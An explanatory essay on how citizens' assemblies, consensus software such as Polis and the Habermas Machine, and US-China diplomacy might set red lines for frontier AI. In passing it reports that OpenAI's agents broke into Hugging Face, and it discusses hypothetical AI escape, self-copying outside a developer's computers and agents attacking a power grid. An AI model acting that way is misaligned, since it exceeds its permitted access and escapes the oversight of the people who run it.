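One explanation is that people who have studied AI simply prefer supervision to prohibition, which would fit the American polls in which most voters chose mandatory safety measures over a ban. But hardly anyone has asked an assembly about a ban. The European panel, for example, was about how to strengthen democracy, so it had no particular reason to consider whether a company should train a superintelligence. Recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 EU countries, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, and a draw among those interested filled the 150 places. The members met three times over three months. The Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*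 lists AI among their main topics, along with political transparency, social media and technological sovereignty. They also discussed media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reported that their recommendations included lifelong learning and more transparent institutions.

Five of the six exercises took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their participants had less reason to think that an AI system might escape.

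Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" that would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether a company may collect or use people's data, for instance to train an AI model, and on what conditions. Refusal would be a normal answer. Nobody has tried this yet. Assemblies of the same kind could decide whether any company may build a particular kind of dangerous AI and, if so, what it would have to prove first.

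It is harder to tell whether opinions converged. The Swiss members rated their satisfaction with their final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, and nobody rated it negatively. But it is easy to agree that a country needs "responsible and ethical practices". The Belgian members dealt with disagreement more openly. On the last day everyone commented on the draft, and the panel either worked each comment into the text or printed it at the end (Missions Publiques, 2024).

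Members of the Swiss assembly also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning. This may surprise campaigners who expect people to grow more alarmed as they learn more, as the discussion groups in Britain's GM Nation? debate did. But there was no control group, so the change could be due to the speakers, members' enjoyment of each other's company or the news during that fortnight.

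Taiwan is the clearest case of a government acting on an assembly's conclusions. Its digital ministry, which had taken part in an international series of "alignment assemblies" on AI in 2023, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers in March 2024 and convened a group online. Scam advertisements, many with AI-generated celebrities, were already a political problem, so the legislature might well have acted without the assembly. But the assembly gave legislators evidence that strict duties on platforms would be popular. The assembly's question was also narrow, and the ministry that asked it could draft a law.

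Companies have moved more slowly. In 2022 Meta ran a forum on bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. It held two on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, covering questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long a company may keep their data. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore treats these forums as proof that the method works on a large scale, but wants Meta to replace "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" with a permanent institution. In 2025 Stanford announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. These forums deal with how products should behave, and a company can accept the public's advice on that without changing which models it trains next.

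### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister when it held its assembly, want to ask the larger question. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one, in a proposal published by Democracy Without Borders in 2024.

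*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown, argues that companies and governments would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. For that, somebody has to verify what each laboratory is doing, and somebody whom all sides believe has to vouch for it. Amodei and Altman have promised to let outside evaluators in, which helps with verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so rival companies have little reason to trust the verdict, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly could be more credible if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

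Landemore had described how a worldwide process might work a month earlier, in an essay on the broader question of what AI is for. It would have three stages:

- a quick consultation through the chatbots that people already use, which could produce a draft within months
- online discussions among people from many countries, who would test and correct the draft
- local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace what came before

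If time ran out, the world would at least have the draft from the first stage. The final text would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. Those that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Landemore admits that plenty of governments violate the Universal Declaration every day.

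The case for independence is strong, since neither the US nor the Chinese government would trust the other's regulator. But they may not trust a few hundred ordinary citizens either. A Chinese member might not feel free to say that China should slow down, and the US government might suspect that member of speaking for Beijing. The assembly would also need to see the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, and a company is very unlikely to show more to ordinary citizens than to professional evaluators.

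Speed is the other difficulty. The European panel's sessions alone took three months, and some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. For example, the assembly might require regulators to halt training if a model copies itself outside its developer's computers, and evaluators would then decide whether that had happened. Assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should bear and at reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are badly placed to diagnose a technical incident or choose an emergency response, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information.

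DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues for local ones instead, because people in different places have different values and know how AI affects them. The argument is persuasive for AI in hospitals or schools, but it doesn't help much with a model that could attack computers anywhere, since the people of one city can't consent to that risk on behalf of everyone else.

The organisation most likely to run a global assembly has not yet held one on AI. In 2021, campaigners and researchers organised a Global Assembly on climate change. They picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates in each place. Its successor held a 2026 assembly on food and climate, whose members included a dairy farmer from western Uganda and an Indigenous leader from Colombia. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* describes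 the successor as a long-term model for other global issues.

### The Citizens' Track

A coalition of research institutes and campaign groups is trying to connect citizens' assemblies on AI to the United Nations. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announced the coalition's white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The coalition took the idea from climate talks, where campaigners launched a similar citizens' track at COP30, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026).

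Under the Citizens' Track, communities would hold their own assemblies using shared evidence and materials, and a transnational assembly might sit alongside them. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks those running international talks to create "docking points", fixed places on the agenda where delegates consider the assemblies' conclusions. In its submission to the UN, the coalition suggested that the July meeting identify questions for public deliberation and invite assemblies around the world to report back in 2027 (Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).

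The docking points are the most useful part of the plan, because many assemblies have failed because no one was obliged to listen to them. So far the docking points are only a request. More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes, but that phrase usually means companies, universities and campaign groups, not people chosen by lottery. In September the coalition was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to its site, Citizens' Track on AI. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, which leaves little time to run many assemblies well.

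Davies also says that inclusive processes cut through geopolitical and corporate gridlock, but it is hard to think of an assembly that has changed a great power's policy on something that power considered vital to its security. Another limit is that the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In the American study of 100 uses of AI, people objected most to letting it decide whether to launch nuclear bombs. An assembly that reached the same conclusion would have to send it somewhere other than the Dialogue.

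Democracy Without Borders has proposed that the UN General Assembly use its power under Article 22 of the UN Charter to create a standing framework for global citizens' assemblies. Any UN body could then convene an assembly when it needed one. These assemblies would also be advisory.

### Who chooses the question and the speakers

Organisers can determine much of an assembly's result by choosing its question. A company that asks how its chatbots should behave will not hear that it should stop training larger models. Organisers could instead let members discuss whatever they like. European Democracy Hub reports that some people in the European Commission wanted this for the Conference on the Future of Europe, a large exercise that ended in 2022, while others wanted to confine it to matters within the EU's powers. But GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, an essay by someone who took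 part in the Conference, warns that a permanent assembly without a clear focus is "a recipe for disappointment" and calls for concrete questions and political backing.

The Danish method, in which the organisers chose the subject and the panel wrote the questions, was a good compromise. Before an assembly on frontier AI, supporters and opponents of a ban could agree on the main question, and members could then add options that both sides had left out.

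Critics also worry about experts with something to gain. The Swiss assembly's main speaker worked for the institution that organised it. The assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples. Members may have wanted to fund universities anyway, since 57% of respondents to the survey beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this doesn't rule out bias, because people can't easily notice the absence of an argument they have never heard.

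Almost every AI expert has some stake in the debate, so letting each side choose its own witnesses, and letting assembly members call more, is more realistic than looking for neutral ones. The Cambridge board on gene splicing also heard from both sides.

### Small numbers, ignored advice and missing mandates

Forty people are too few to measure public opinion. Even with a random sample and no refusals, a vote of 24 to 16 would be compatible with anything from about 45% to 75% support among people who had gone through the same process. With 150 members, the margin of error is still about eight points either way. Meta's 2023 forum had 1,545 participants and a smaller margin overall, but it had fewer than 400 participants per country, so the margin for each country was about five points.

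Defenders reply that an assembly's job is to find out which reasons and compromises people accept after thinking hard, not to measure how many people hold each view. That is fair, but politicians often cite the result as what the public would want if it were well informed. Running three or four assemblies on the same question, with different organisers and speakers, would be one way to test that claim. If all of them wanted to forbid the same kind of system, it would be much less likely that the result was due to chance or a persuasive speaker.

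Governments can also ignore the advice. In 2019 and 2020, a French convention of 150 citizens wrote 149 proposals on climate change, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, by a supporter of assemblies, counts more than 60% of them as implemented. The environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up about 10% in full. The two figures differ mostly because of how weakened versions of proposals are counted. The convention's members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

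The Commission did base a strategy on another European panel's November 2025 recommendations on fairness between generations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly*. But a strategy is easier for a government to adopt than a law that restrains a profitable industry. The European Policy Centre says an "invisible ceiling" limits citizen participation in the EU, and traces it partly to fears among European and national institutions that they would lose power to each other. Governments can make advice harder to ignore by committing themselves in advance. In Belgium's German-speaking community, parliament must debate the recommendations of its citizens' assembly and explain why it rejects any of them.

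The hardest objection to citizens' assemblies is that people without a seat did not elect the members and cannot vote them out. A person who loses a job because an assembly recommended a ban might reasonably ask who gave 40 strangers the right to decide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers rely too much on lotteries and temporary assemblies, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics through which people act together. Parties and unions are examples. A union can still be there to respond if a company breaks its promise after an assembly has disbanded.

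A referendum can give an assembly's recommendations the mandate they lack, though voters may disagree with the assembly. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In British Columbia, an assembly backed a new voting system by 146 to 7 in 2004. The next year 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39% did. Assembly members had spent months studying electoral systems, but most voters had not, and many had barely heard of the assembly.

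The United States has never held a national referendum, so an American assembly on frontier AI would have to persuade Congress instead. It might do this best by answering a question Congress has avoided, such as what chance of catastrophe is too high, and by publishing how the assembly's Democratic and Republican members voted. A Republican senator could then see whether conservatives still opposed a limit after hearing both sides for several days.

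## Software that looks for agreement in large groups

Citizens' assemblies are small because people can only discuss a subject properly with a few others at a time. Some software is designed to find what thousands of people could agree on without their having to meet. In the oldest kind, people vote on each other's short statements. Newer kinds use language models to write the statements, or to join the discussion on people's behalf. Any of these could help draft a red line for AI, and AI companies have built or tested all three.

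### Polis

Polis is an open-source program that dates from 2012. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports that Taiwan used it in a consultation on how to regulate Uber, and that Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its own meetings.

The organiser starts by writing some statements, typically about 23. Participants see one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, which prevents quarrels, but they can add short statements of their own. The software plots each person as a point on a map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the points into groups. It then looks for statements that every group agrees with.

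The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the score it uses. For each group, one calculates

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups together. The extra 1 and 2 give a statement a neutral value of one half in any group that hasn't voted on it yet, and they stop the first few votes from counting for too much.

Suppose the software has sorted 100 people into a group of 80 and a group of 20. If 76 people in the large group and 4 in the small one agree with statement A, its score is (77/82) × (5/22), or about 0.21. If 60 people in the large group and 15 in the small one agree with statement B, its score is (61/82) × (16/22), or about 0.54. B ranks well above A, although only 75 people agree with B and 80 agree with A.

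| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 0.21 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.54 |
| C | 72 | 18 | 90 | 0.77 |
| D | 80 | 10 | 90 | 0.49 |

C and D each have ten opponents, but C's are spread across both groups, while D's are all in the small group and make up half of it. The score therefore protects a minority only if its members also vote alike on other things, so that the software groups them together. Ten people who share only a well-founded fear of one kind of AI would hardly affect the score.

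The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges that the score can vary a lot depending on how the software groups participants. The score also depends on the number of groups, so a statement with 75% support in every group scores about 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five.

Polis chooses between two and five groups, so it will divide even a crowd that mostly agrees. It redraws the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous result, but the data organisers publish don't include the intermediate groupings. When Gelauff regrouped people using only the final votes, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations. Neither grouping is necessarily wrong when they differ, but before an organiser announces that "both camps" accept a red line, they should check that the camps still appear when someone repeats the calculation.

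### A constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults, all somewhat familiar with generative AI, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical and off-topic statements, leaving 275.

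The software found two groups. The researchers wanted a constitution similar in length to Anthropic's own, so they kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in both groups. That is a demanding standard, but the researchers did not base it on a view of how much agreement is enough.

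The team then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution did as well as the other on language and mathematics tests, and showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. Members of the public had produced rules that engineers could use, and only about half of their ideas overlapped with Anthropic's.

However, most of the rules that passed were hard to oppose. One was that the model should prefer "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, also lists statements that failed. One put the common good before individual rights and another put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how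 to apply it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because neither group could impose a rule that the other rejected. But it doesn't help people whose objections are scattered across both groups, or users of the model outside the United States.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank the statements that somebody has thought to write. The Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested it on 5,734 British adults. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on each:

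1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The software counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. People rank those drafts themselves, and each person writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The models produce revised statements that take account of the criticisms. People rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

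The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the offer of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This small advantage over briefly trained volunteers doesn't show that the software is better than a professional facilitator. The software is much faster than the volunteers, though, taking seconds rather than minutes.

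The revisions seem to have had a larger effect. Between 64% and 68% of people preferred the revised statement to the original. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so another experiment included revisions that ignored their criticisms, and people ranked those lower. Group members' views on the question also moved closer together after they used the machine, but not after they exchanged opinions without it.

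*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later paper by members of the team, reports that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave the minority more weight than its numbers would suggest. When a group is deciding on a red line, this could bring out a serious objection that the majority had missed, but it could also weaken a ban that most people wanted.

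The participants never spoke to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, responds to the experiment by arguing that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Someone who has lost a job to AI can answer questions about it in an assembly, but in the experiment they could only have submitted a paragraph to a model.

### Agents that deliberate for people

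Polis and the Habermas Machine need people to take part directly. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take their place. Each agent interviews one person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts the policy. Most of these researchers also work at Google DeepMind.

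The researchers first tried this on personas, simulated people with life stories written by a language model. In 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action, while only 10 set a penalty for deliberate sabotage or false reports. The personas rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views. They also rated another group's policy 3.97, which is high enough that the policies probably didn't settle much.

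A fixed budget, in which giving more to one priority meant giving less to another, produced more disagreement. On AI in biological research, for example, the agents had to divide 100% among holding developers responsible for bioweapons made with their AI, giving scientists freedom from tight restrictions, developing new treatments, and restricting AI's use.

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each worked on such budgets in three ways, in random order. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On average they rated direct participation 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

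Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. The figure was only about 58% in the ratings they gave when comparing all three processes at the end, and about 40% in the ratings they gave during the discussions.

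"Direct participation" also meant arguing with four AI agents, and some people found it hard to keep up. Nobody in the study had a discussion with other people. When the researchers asked participants to compare such a discussion with sending an agent, opinion split evenly. The experiment therefore supports the view that sending an agent is better than giving one's views to a single chatbot, but it provides little evidence on how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

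How people instruct their agents also matters. In 5,947 further discussions between agents representing personas, the researchers randomly varied the instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each persona wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for specific numbers. They also did better if they spoke later in each round or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agents running on Mistral Large did worst.

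In a repeat with only Google's models, a persona's own group produced a budget 6.2 percentage points closer to the persona's wishes than other groups did. Each extra ten words per message brought the budget 0.36 points closer, so going from 5 words to 100 brought it about 3.4 points closer. Telling an agent to write longer messages therefore gained a persona more than half as much as being represented at all. Organisers could limit message length and give everyone the same model, but then everyone's agent would share that model's blind spots.

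In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe Habermolt, a public website they built where agents take part in discussions for their users. Each agent keeps a memory of its user's views and can join discussions while the user is away. The agents write possible group statements and rank them, and an election rule picks the winner. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

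Users could correct anything their agent had said, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. If a government used such agents to consult the public on a red line for AI, it could receive a million endorsements that very few of the users had read.

### What this means for red lines

All three methods reward agreement, so they favour vague wording. "AI must stay under human control" would almost certainly score higher on Polis than "no company may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence", but only the second specifies what a company may not do. Polis users also vote on one statement at a time, as in the agree-or-disagree poll questions that exaggerate support for a ban. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

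An organiser could make the score more useful to a legislature by using political parties as the groups. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch. That proposal would score 0.73, just enough to pass the cut-off in Anthropic's experiment. Congress would still have to decide who may use the switch and when.

Specific proposals aren't necessarily unpopular, though. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a group statement and concluded that the most representative statements tend to be the least useful to a policymaker. But their judges were two AI models, which gave very different ratings to a statement written to be specific. One rated it more representative of users than an ordinary summary 87% of the time, and the other only 26%. Real users might have agreed with either rating.

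Organisers could also require participants to specify in every statement what it would forbid, who would check compliance and what the public would give up, and then make people choose between rival versions. The budget experiment shows that forcing people to choose brings out disagreement. It is an imperfect guide to prohibitions, however, because a budget can give everyone part of what they want, whereas a company either trains a model or doesn't.

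The software can also steer the result. Polis's formula for choosing which statement to show next favours popular ones. After ten votes, a statement that everybody liked gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal one that everybody disliked. A proposed ban that its first ten readers disliked might reach few others. The Habermas Machine shows people only the drafts that a model predicts they will like, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that such predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. With pluralistic agents, a chatbot first interviews each person, and chatbots can be very persuasive.

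Defenders can reply that human facilitators steer discussions too, and that nobody can rerun a meeting with a different facilitator. With software, an organiser could feed the same opinions into models from several companies. If they produced much the same red line, it would be hard to blame any one model for it. Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in their machine and concluded that bias did not explain the shift in people's views.

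A harder objection to answer is that AI companies may run the process that judges their products. Anthropic asked the public only to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and the moderators removed proposals that this kind of training could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The moderators would probably have removed a demand that Anthropic stop training larger models for the same reason.

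In Anthropic's defence, it left the moderation to its outside partner, published the data and listed its own judgement calls, including some it regretted. Companies also have the money and engineers for such experiments, and Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without help from the method's inventors. But agreeing on a red line doesn't require training a model, so a university or a parliament could run Polis itself, choose the question and publish the votes.

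Anthis and colleagues suggest that pluralistic agents could discuss private information that companies and governments can't readily share. An agent representing a member of the public might then use a company's secret evidence to vote on whether to allow a model. But if the agent voted to allow a dangerous model, the person it represented could not check why. The company that controlled the evidence might also have supplied the agent.

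*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that people should treat the output of such systems as a guide and never as a binding decision. That seems right for red lines, at least until someone has tested the software on a question where people have something to lose. Austria's climate assembly offers a more modest model. Thousands of people could use Polis to propose limits on AI and show which ones appeal to every group. An assembly could then spend its weekends deciding exactly what each limit forbids, which the software does badly.

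## Agreement between countries

If an assembly proposed a red line and Congress made it law, the law would bind only companies that operate in the United States. A company in China could keep training the same kind of model, and Americans would face much the same danger from it. A limit that most voters like can still fail in Congress because legislators fear that American restraint would let China take the lead. Chinese officials have the same fear about the United States.

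Landemore and Tang, who want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI, describe a race between companies inside a race between the American and Chinese governments. An agreement between the two governments would remove the main argument against binding rules in the United States, which is that China would win the race.

### Two models of the race

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so hunters leave only if they doubt that the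 others will stay.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pace AI development or race. The numbers below are invented and show how well one country does in each case.

| | The other country paces | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

A country that is sure its rival will pace should pace too, because 4 is better than 3. If it is sure its rival will race, it should race. If it is unsure, let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when

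4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3

Two governments that both want a slowdown would therefore still race if each thought the other was only 60% likely to slow down.

Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a government expects the winner to dominate the world. Racing then beats pacing by 5 to 4 if the rival paces and by 2 to 0 if the rival races, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paced. More trust would not help, because a country that is certain its rival will pace still gains by racing.

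A government might also think that the danger is small and that it would do better in a race than in a joint slowdown. Neither model fits that government. It would race even if inspectors could guarantee that everyone else was slowing down, and campaigners would have to convince it of the danger before it would be interested in a treaty.

### Which game the governments seem to be playing

A government in a stag hunt would slow down if it could be sure its rival would too. So it should be willing to pay for inspections, accept them on its own territory and state the conditions on which it would slow down. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would like inspectors to visit its rival but not itself. If China held back its companies and the United States responded by speeding up, that would be strong evidence against a stag hunt.

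Statements by national leaders are weaker evidence. However dangerous it thinks AI is, the country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down, and the country ahead may exaggerate its reluctance to get better terms.

President Trump's statements may not be strong evidence, but they don't fit a stag hunt, in which each country would restrain AI if it expected the other to do the same. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Before meeting President Xi Jinping two days later, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and the newspaper took this as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi said that AI's development should always remain under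 human control. His statement seems to fit a stag hunt better, but it doesn't commit China to anything measurable.

The companies fit the model better. Amodei and Altman have said they want to slow down if others do, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to make that possible. Landemore and Tang may well be right about the companies but too hopeful about at least one of the governments. Neither government seems to face much pressure at home for a treaty, since people in both countries showed no preference for international rules in the seven-country survey.

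### What Trump and Xi have agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House reported that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "AI".

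A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a misunderstanding, though it wouldn't slow anyone's AI development. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might think the American government had ordered the attack. The hotline will also show whether either government is willing to report bad news about its own companies, which any treaty would require.

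In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their dialogue included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but is vaguer. A drone's choice of a single target may not count as a major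 action, and an officer who approves a thousand targets a day is still involved in every decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The United States and China continued to compete throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

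### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. No government has signed, but the signatories include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and several Chinese academics.

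The campaign deliberately leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. It gives examples without endorsing them, such as bans on AI launching nuclear weapons, copying itself without permission or posing as a human. Several resemble the IDAIS red lines from Beijing. Leaving the list open probably attracted more signatures, but it postponed the hardest task, agreeing on the red lines.

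The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six dangers came up every time:

- help with making weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already want them. Agreeing on a subject is also much easier than agreeing on a rule about it, as governments found in November when they tried to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

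In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign demanded. The deadline was always ambitious. The organisers planned for the UN's July meeting to publish a set of red lines, after which a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Even if this plan had succeeded, negotiations would only have started by then, and there would have been no working enforcement.

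Senior UN officials have taken up parts of the demand. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in September for red lines, independent verification and common safety limits. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year. This in effect moves the target to late 2027.

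### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give every country a voice, and a scientific panel to give them all the same evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres opened the meeting by warning that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The priorities discussed included red lines, safety, transparency and help for countries that lack computing power. The meeting ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

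Many of the countries involved have no frontier AI companies to restrain, and they worry at least as much about being left out. Guterres made his November appeal at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where participants wanted an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's official call to action urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. A treaty might attract more of these countries if it offered them computing power in return for accepting limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, promising help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

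### Blinding lasers

The history of weapons is a better test than speeches of whether public revulsion can produce a treaty. By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought doctors and military experts together to describe the effects of such injuries. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes, when a Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser.

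The United States at first resisted a ban on blinding laser weapons but changed its position in September 1995. The following month, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to prohibit the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), before any army had used them widely. China and Russia later joined the ban, but the United States did not join until 2009.

The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle someone temporarily. They gave up little, since they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Horror at deliberate blinding clearly contributed to the ban, but armies have kept other horrible weapons that they found more useful.

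### Autonomous weapons

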